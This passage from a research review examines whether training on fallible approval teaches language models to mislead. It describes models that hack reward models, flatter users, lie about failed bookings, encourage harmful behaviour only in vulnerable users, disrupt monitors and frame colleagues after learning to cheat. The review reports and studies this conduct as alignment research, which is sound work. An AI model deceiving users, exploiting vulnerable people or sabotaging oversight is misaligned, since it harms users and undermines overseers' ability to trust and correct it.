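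They found two likely causes in the code. First, the code cut off each story so early that the model usually lacked the information to answer the question. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and estimated that 86–88% of questions had become unanswerable. Second, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model could therefore rarely improve its answers, and the reward model could not have detected the improvement, so training mostly rewarded arguments that sounded right.

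Chandna and colleagues then fixed the experiment. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reward and accuracy now rose together during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

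The repair doesn't show which change mattered. Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs contradicts this. In that run, they removed most of the story again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove that pattern, and they didn't test which.

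They also didn't recruit new human judges. They defined reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy fell, but the original judges became easier to fool while accuracy stayed roughly level. A model could avoid hacking in this narrow sense and still learn to argue more persuasively for its wrong answers.

Even if the repaired model's remaining mistakes had become much more convincing, its readers would probably have ended up with no more false beliefs than before training. Suppose its wrong answers fooled people 70.2% of the time, as often as the original trained model's did. At 72% accuracy, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and believed. By the same rough calculation, the figure is about 22% for the original model before training and 35% after it.

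The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the flaws in the reward model were part of the design, because real judges with little time also work from limited information. In a longer reply, they added that common training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have this problem. They had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception.

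This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since raters often see less than the model they are judging, but it doesn't adequately justify hiding the passage from the model being trained. The human judges had the whole passage and the model did not, and no sensible developer would train a model to answer questions about text it hasn't seen. Wen and colleagues had also presented their methods as standard practice, without mentioning the missing text.

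The reading experiment is still informative about tasks a model can't do. Like the model in the earlier table that solved only 10 of 100 tasks, the reading model could earn little extra reward through honest work, and it became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Developers who train models on tasks far beyond the models' abilities, with raters who can't check the answers, should expect a similar result even if their code has no bugs.

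The programming result has held up better, though nobody has rerun it. The original code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues think this could have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. A bigger weakness is that the result depends on ten student judges and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

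The programming reward also came from an automated grader that imitated how people check code. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on shallow checks can fool human judges who make similar checks, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from paid raters' judgments.

### Users who approve of bad advice

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They think feedback from end users has already had this effect in real products, and Carroll had earlier helped to study it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by another language model. The researchers then trained it towards the conversations that users rated best and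 away from those they rated worst. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely, and used four settings:

- Therapy: a user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approves of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage it and sometimes explained how.
- Booking: the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
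- Advice: a user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and gives better ratings later if it turns out to be pleasant. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Politics: a user asks a question that reveals a political opinion. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

These habits appeared within a few rounds and grew stronger with more training, even though the starting model rarely behaved this way and the training method had no special way of searching for manipulative answers. The researchers saw similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

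All the users in these first runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Most were independent and disapproved of harmful encouragement. The rest approved of it and were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

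Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve of harmful encouragement, while the rest approve of honest advice. Each user gives 1 point to the kind of answer they approve of and 0 to the other kind. Giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.98, giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 0.02, and encouraging only the vulnerable users earns 1.00. Targeting adds only 0.02 to the average earned by honest advice, so developers watching the reward would hardly notice it. But training compares answers to similar users, and among vulnerable users harmful encouragement always scores higher.

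The chatbot needed some clue about who was vulnerable, which the researchers put in the description of the user. The experiment still worked when the description didn't call the user gullible. In practice, a user's earlier messages or the chatbot's memory of past conversations could provide similar clues.

This is the clearest evidence so far of a model adapting its behavior to the weaknesses of the people who judge it. But "encourage users who sound dependent" is also a simple rule, like "claim success when the log is long" in the earlier example. Williams and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot would change its advice if told that dependent users now punished harmful encouragement.

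The researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so. It was often willing to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's supposed benefit, but rarely expressed an openly harmful motive. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

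The reasoning therefore doesn't settle whether the chatbot was manipulating people on purpose, but its behaviour was selective and harmful either way. A person who convinces themselves that a vulnerable friend needs encouragement can do as much harm as one who knows better, and may be more persuasive.

Published tests of sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as before, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. General tests rarely include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

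The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie that users would eventually have discovered, and learned to talk people out of booking instead. A user it persuades not to go to New York because of the weather may never learn that the booking tool was broken.

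The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble and instructed language models to approve of bad behaviour, and they concede that the feedback in their advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the 2% result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. That is plausible for therapy, and the booking result requires even weaker assumptions about users, because even sensible people can't see a hidden error.

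Williams and colleagues also explain why this is harder with paid raters. A model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Raters who chat with the model before judging it are an exception, because their messages reveal something about them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added users' approval to the training rewards for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released in April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

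OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, but the reward from users' clicks is 1.5 points higher for the flattering answer. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 points. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.25. The two answers tie at 40%, so a small change in the weights near that point could reverse what the model learns. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

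Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests with good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the positive results from users over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

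The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured approval partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had gone into the training reward. If a model has learned to exploit a judge, the same kind of judge will mistake the exploitation for progress, which is why the testers, who were judging something else, were useful.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and later promised to treat behaviour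 problems as grounds for delaying a release.

The episode is better evidence than a simulation in one respect, because millions of real people used the model. But it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training the same model with and without the thumbs-up reward. User feedback probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

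Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable people. It flattered users so widely that the problem became obvious within days. People who expect cosmetic misalignment would predict roughly this, except that encouraging someone's anger or a rash decision can do harm well beyond the conversation. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

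### How much agreement people reward

Researchers were studying sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user asked "Are you sure?", they often apologised for correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

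Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from one of Anthropic's public datasets to see whether people's preferences were to blame for models' tendency to agree with users. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then estimated how much each feature affected a rater's choice. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

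Optimising against Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. People and reward models generally preferred a truthful correction to a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake, but not always. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably one cause of sycophancy, though many later writers treated them as the main cause.

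Two newer studies make that doubtful. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement with the user. People who prefer agreeable answers don't necessarily prefer flattery, since agreeing with a correct claim is good advice. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, used a language model to grade tens of thousands of answers from three collections of human comparisons.

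| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, website visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often, and the effect was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena visitors still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. For the same kinds of claims, the margin was 3.4 points among the paid raters of HH-RLHF, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

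This fits the idea that people judging their own conversations are easier to flatter than paid raters, but the three groups also differed in other ways. They saw different questions and followed different instructions, and HH-RLHF's raters judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that rewarding a model for deserved agreement can still teach it that agreement is rewarded in general.

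Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, approached the question from the other end. They measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues back. Another measured how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and the last measured how often it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. These are the averages across the three models:

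| Test | After learning to predict text | After imitating good answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The biggest single increase after the imitation stage came when OLMo 3 trained on tasks with checkable answers, a stage that used no human preferences. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

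Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data is more to blame for sycophancy than users' preferences. Their results count against the common claim that RLHF creates sycophancy. But they don't fully rule out a role for human raters, because example answers can come from existing models, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own training. If raters' preferences shaped those older models, new models could learn to flatter by imitating them.

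The three open models also learned mostly from fixed collections of comparisons, not from repeated rounds in which a model changes its behaviour and the same kind of judge rewards the result. That repetition made Williams and colleagues' chatbots much worse. Even if an average dataset contains only a weak preference for flattery, a model that keeps producing new answers and receiving approval can find the cases where the preference is strong.

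Sycophancy can also increase after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Even placing a conversation with a different person there had some effect. The study shows that current models become more agreeable when given more information about a user, which is the kind of information that made targeting possible in the simulated therapy sessions. It doesn't show that the models had learned to exploit users, because nobody was rewarding them at that point.

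### Misleading in general and misleading particular people

The evidence that feedback has taught models to mislead is stronger for users than for paid raters. In the simulated experiments, training on user feedback caused models to mislead, and the GPT-4o update shows that a related problem can reach a real product despite testing. I would put much less weight on the experiments meant to represent paid raters, because the reading result depended on a badly broken set-up, and the programming result is small and used a substitute for human ratings. Paid raters' comparisons do modestly favor agreement, but this accounts for little of the sycophancy in the open models that researchers have traced stage by stage.

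Models trained on feedback from imitations of paid raters learned a general skill at making wrong work convincing. This skill worked on strangers and stayed within the task, so the behaviour was cosmetic in form, although a convincing wrong program could still do serious damage. The simulated chatbots trained on user feedback instead learned to recognise the people who would reward harmful advice and gave it only to them. Nobody has shown such targeting in a deployed model, but the tests OpenAI relied on in April 2025 would probably not have detected it.

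## Whether the habit spreads beyond the misjudged tasks

The simulated chatbots learned to encourage vulnerable users, and did so in the same kinds of conversation that had earned them approval. People who expect cosmetic misalignment can accept that result, because a habit that stays where it was rewarded is a limited problem. Cotra expects that if training on misjudged work teaches a model to manipulate its judges, the model will also behave worse on tasks that nobody misjudged.

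Testing whether the habit spreads requires two models that differ only in whether their training rewarded bad work, and a set of tasks unlike those used in training. Several groups have run such experiments, but none of those described here trained a model on real people's mistaken judgments. Some researchers chose the bad answers themselves, some built automated graders with deliberate faults, and some used approval from language models playing users. The results apply to human raters only to the extent that these substitutes resemble a rater who is usually right.

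### From flattery to tampering

In an influential early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language model assistants on a sequence of increasingly exploitable tasks, starting with mild gaming and ending with manipulation of the reward itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants that had learned the easier exploits were more likely to find the later ones, and in some cases tampered with their reward without any training on tampering. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that standard safety training did not prevent this.

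This makes Cotra's story more plausible, since the assistants reached a serious exploit through small steps. But Denison and colleagues designed the steps, and every task had a grader to exploit. The experiment shows that some exploits lead to others, but not whether an assistant that flatters its raters becomes less honest in conversations that nobody scores.

### Learning from bad examples

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

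In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues tested whether cheating on harmless tasks has a similar effect. They trained models on examples of low-stakes reward hacking. The models went on to exploit graders in new settings, and in some cases they also misbehaved more broadly.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples, asked the trained models eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and had another model judge the answers. Models trained on the cheating examples gave some misaligned answers, but models trained on closely matched examples without the cheating did not, so the change came from the cheating rather than from the extra training.

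Training can have this effect even when the examples involve no cheating, deception or harm. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It too began giving misaligned answers, while a model trained to express popular tastes did not.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a wider range of bad examples in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, then tested each copy on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the correct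 answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

Models trained on subtly wrong answers became slightly more misaligned than models trained on obviously wrong ones. This matters because raters are more likely to approve subtle mistakes than blunders. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd responses, which the researchers counted as incoherent.

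The same researchers also found that when they mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment depended on how much of the data was wrong. When they used natural data written by people, it appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These limits matter because raters usually approve far more good answers than bad ones.

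A small share of bad data can make a model less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data and tested whether the resulting models lied under pressure. One test, MASK, treats a model's answer to a plain question as its belief, then checks whether the answer changes when the model has a reason to say something else, such as a product to sell. When 1% of the data was wrong, honesty fell by 25% in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

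A second test, DeceptionBench, looks for answers that contradict a model's own written reasoning. Llama's deception rate on this test did not clearly rise until about 30% of its training data was bad. With 5% bad data, the rate was 21.1%, lower than the 25.7% for a Llama model trained only on clean data. The amount of bad data that makes a model more deceptive therefore depends heavily on the model and the test.

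### Rewarding wrong answers

Models in RLHF learn from scores rather than by copying bad answers, so the OpenAI researchers also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They built one automated grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and another that rewarded accurate ones, and used both on code and on health, legal and car advice.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned on unrelated prompts as training continued. The models also became less coherent, so the researchers tested the last version of each that was incoherent less than 5% of the time. Because a reward score contains far less information than a written example, they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

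The grader that rewarded inaccuracy is unlike any ordinary rater. In the 100-task example, its equivalent would give 1 point for every false claim and nothing for a true one. A model could satisfy such a rater just by being wrong, without learning anything about what the rater overlooks. The experiment shows that scores alone can cause broad misalignment, but it doesn't show that occasional mistaken scores do.

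OpenAI's result on real coding tasks is more relevant. Models that learned to hack the rewards became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. This is worse than cosmetic misalignment, since sabotaging oversight can do harm well beyond the original task, but it isn't the general malice that the bad advice produced.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its coding environments became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a similar experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, run to find out whether this happens outside Anthropic's training. The researchers gave models programming problems whose tests had three loopholes, one of which let a model pass by ending the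 program with a signal that everything had succeeded.

The researchers used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes, then gave it the problems without hints. As a control, they repeated the reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

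All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs with hints, but only the Olmo models did so after reading the documents. The researchers then gave the models six tests of misalignment. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour in some of the worst runs:

| Model and source of the hints | Average of six tests | Open-ended questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
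| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 1.3% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The behaviour was more uneven across tests than the averages show. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the average over six tests was 12.8 points, and 10.8 of those came from the test of framing a colleague, where the model scored 65. The same model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the open-ended questions.

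The controls make the results less clear. After reading the documents, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned when it learned to cheat than when the loopholes were closed. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because its control also became more misaligned. The largest GPT-OSS model barely changed in the runs with prompts. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the model learned to cheat but became less misaligned. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before either had earned any reward for cheating.

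Golechha and colleagues call the emergent misalignment inconsistent, and their results support this. Cheating on faulty tests sometimes leads to serious misconduct elsewhere, but it often doesn't. The study used tests with loopholes and involved no human judgment.

### Approval from simulated users

Hu and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of a model with fallible judges. They wrote 50 scenarios in which someone seeks help from an AI therapist, and had a language model play the users. Each user scored the assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, after a conversation. Some users were biased and approved of answers that supported harmful behaviour.

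The researchers trained the assistant to imitate the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations. They also tried KTO, which additionally trains the model away from low-scoring conversations. They then tested the assistant on DeceptionBench, which is not about therapy. Before training, the assistant's deception rate was 26.9%.

| Biased users | Deception after imitation | Deception after KTO |
|---|---|---|
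| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that 10% biased users were enough to make the model more deceptive. After imitation, the deception rate was only 2.6 percentage points higher than for the model trained without biased users. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have roughly 180 questions, so the increase amounts to a handful of answers, and the rate was lower with 20% biased users than with 10%. The rise at 50% and above is more convincing, at least for imitation. Imitation and KTO have identical results at 0%, in every subcategory, so the KTO runs may not have had their own control.

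*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, repeated the experiment with four larger open models of up to 235 billion parameters. The team compared training on conversations that biased users preferred with training on those that normal users preferred. Models trained on the biased users' choices lied more under pressure with both training methods, and the difference was larger with imitation.

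Of the experiments described here, these come closest to testing whether misplaced approval teaches dishonesty that carries over to other tasks. But the approved conversations also contained unethical advice. The model may have become less honest by copying bad conduct, as GPT-4o did when it copied bad car advice, rather than by learning that pleasing people is rewarded. Researchers could check this by training another model on equally harmful conversations that users had not liked.

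Both teams acknowledge that simulated users are a limitation. Hu and colleagues considered recruiting real users, but thought it would be expensive and that people with the right biases would be especially hard to find.

### When safety training helps

If the misconduct spreads because training disturbs a model's good behaviour, earlier safety training might prevent it. The OpenAI researchers compared ordinary models with versions trained only to be helpful. Safety training made no meaningful difference when the models were trained to copy wrong answers, but when graders rewarded wrong answers, the versions without it became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary models.

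They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. Turner similarly argued that training cannot strengthen a plan the model never produces. A model trained to copy someone else's bad answers doesn't have to produce one first.

Eshuijs and colleagues studied this protection in more detail. They trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters on approval from simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful answers. They tested whether a model picks up the habit, but not whether it spreads to other tasks.

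They adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings from Williams and colleagues' work. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it treated users who rewarded harm than users who didn't. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited the users who rewarded harm less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. A correlation of −1 would mean that every larger model exploited them less than every smaller one. But in the other two settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics.

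To find out why, the researchers gradually changed the advice setting to resemble the therapy setting. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger model size and greater exploitation. To bring the correlation close to the therapy result, they also had to describe the vulnerable users explicitly and remove differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models were apparently more cautious when given clear warnings, but also better at detecting and exploiting users who wrote as though seeking validation.

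Safety training, rather than size, protected models in the therapy setting. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. But the researchers could not reliably tell in advance which models safety training would protect. Three of the Qwen models started with no difference between the two groups of users, but one of them ended up exploiting the vulnerable group more than two smaller models did.

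The training method also affects the protection. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to each prompt, whereas Williams and colleagues gathered 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best and ten worst. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 200 attempts. A set of five answers then has about a 2.5% chance of including a harmful one, while a set of 160 conversations has about a 55% chance. A harmful conversation that scores well could become one of the ten positive examples. Developers who pick the most popular conversations from a large collection may therefore teach a model to do something it almost never did before.

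### A strategy, a character or a set of habits

Researchers have at least three explanations for why misconduct might spread, and they lead to different predictions about where it should appear.

Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a learned strategy of exploiting graders, in which a model rewarded for many exploits starts to treat the grader as separate from the task and looks for the easiest way to satisfy the grader. If so, the misconduct should appear wherever someone checks the model's work, but there is no obvious reason to expect the model to recommend robbing a bank in a casual conversation.

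Training may also change the character the model enacts. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and the helpful assistant is only one of them. If developers train it on bad conduct, it may shift towards a character who would behave that way, and that character would misbehave even when it gained nothing by doing so.

The explanation closest to the reflex reading is that training produces separate local habits. Each exploit would then appear only in situations like those where it earned reward, and other kinds of misconduct would need a different cause.

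OpenAI's researchers have the most direct evidence for a change of character. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into millions of simpler features. One feature that became more active corresponded to what they call a "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice.

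Some of the o3-mini models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned characters such as a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least in models trained on insecure code, where further training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it.

A change of character would also explain the effect of unpopular tastes, where the model had no grader to exploit. But Cotra fears a different kind of character, one that plays the training game. A model that recommends bank robbery to a stranger fails to look good, and its developers can easily notice. It is still dangerous in that its misconduct carries over to new settings.

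The experiments with coding tests fit this explanation less well. OpenAI found deception and sabotage of oversight without broad malice, which is closer to what one would expect from a model that had learned to get past whoever checks its work. Disrupting a monitor, as in the UK experiments, also fits that strategy. Framing a colleague fits it only if the model was trying to avoid blame.

The Olmo models' fairly good answers to open-ended questions do not establish that their character stayed the same. Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, the standard way of producing emergent misalignment. Its average misalignment rose by about four percentage points, but its answers to open-ended questions hardly changed. Small open models may not express a malicious character in the way GPT-4o does.

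There is also some evidence that the habit can stay within the tasks where the model learned it. Golechha and colleagues noticed that a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model made the written reasoning less faithful. In these runs, the model would often work on a real solution in its reasoning and then cheat anyway. The researchers suspect that it had memorised the exploit, and that this may be why its misconduct spread less, but they saw this in only a few runs and haven't tested it thoroughly.

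If they are right, an exploit that a model performs by rote is less likely to spread than one it reasons about, which would help reconcile the cosmetic view with Cotra's. A confident tone learned from raters might stay in the kinds of reports where it earned approval, while a lie planned to exploit something a rater tends to miss might affect how the model behaves elsewhere. None of these experiments directly compared rote exploits with reasoned ones.

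### Permitting the bad behaviour

Researchers can test the explanations by changing what the bad behaviour implies about the model without changing the behaviour. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model with an instruction that permits or requests the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction. If the misconduct spreads because the model has practised an exploit, the instruction should make little difference, since the model still practises it. If it spreads because bad conduct implies a bad character, the instruction should reduce the spread, since an ordinary assistant might do the same thing when told to.

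Suppose a malicious character would write insecure code half the time, and an ordinary assistant 1% of the time. Each insecure program then divides the odds against the malicious character by 50. If those odds start at 1,000 to 1, they fall to 20 to 1 after one program, and after two the malicious character is the more likely author. But if an instruction to write insecure code makes both characters equally likely to write it, the programs are no evidence of which character wrote them. Models don't literally calculate these odds, but Tan and colleagues propose a similar idea, that the instruction explains away the apparent malice.

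Tan and colleagues first showed that the method works on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers once the researchers removed the instruction, though they still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. On insecure code, a more specific instruction that mentioned hidden errors in the model's programs also worked, but a similar one that left out the errors did not.

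The models kept the narrow behaviour but lost most of the broader misalignment, which is evidence that practising an exploit is not enough to make misconduct spread. However, these models copied examples and received no rewards, so they had little chance to learn a strategy for exploiting graders.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) extends the test to models that learned to hack rewards during training. It reports that misalignment increased when models began to hack, while models that never learned to hack showed no such increase. Models trained with an instruction that presented hacking as acceptable were about as well aligned as those that never hacked. A general strategy of exploiting graders would not easily explain this result, because hacking earned reward with or without the instruction.

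The same work also complicates the idea that misconduct spreads because a model disapproves of its own hacking and so takes on a bad character. The researchers trained a model on invented documents so that it would believe reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this belief in debates and under hostile questioning, and judged its own hacks more favourably. Yet the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment as the instruction had. If disapproval were the cause, changing the model's opinion should have helped.

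Tan and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't depend on the model's opinions. An instruction to misbehave makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. In the simplest case, where a model chooses between a good and a bad answer, each bad example pushes it towards the bad answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its existing probability of giving that answer. If the instruction raises p from 2% to 90%, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.10.

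A separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this explanation. Instructions that were better at producing the bad behaviour before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it. The invented documents in *Shallow Beliefs* may have failed because they changed the model's view of hacking without making it much more likely to hack, though this is only a guess.

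Inoculation has not worked consistently in reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times, with instructions ranging from a request to hack to a warning against it. The model learned to hack every time, and fastest when they asked it to. But the highest rates of disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague came from runs with inoculation instructions, which are supposed to reduce such behavior. The researchers used a drift penalty that they later found may reduce emergent misalignment, so they might have seen a clearer pattern without it.

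Even where inoculation seems to work, the misalignment may still be there. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models gave misaligned answers under various later instructions, including harmless ones. Tan and colleagues also found they could bring the misalignment back fairly easily, even with a simple coding instruction they had not used in training.

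The results suggest that an inoculated model may learn to express the bad trait only when something in the context triggers it. They fit better with a model that has learned a malicious character alongside its usual one, and shows whichever the context brings out, than with a local habit or a complete change of character. A local habit of writing insecure code would not produce malicious answers to unrelated questions, and a complete change of character would not need a trigger.

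## Whether the exploitation becomes more serious as models become more capable

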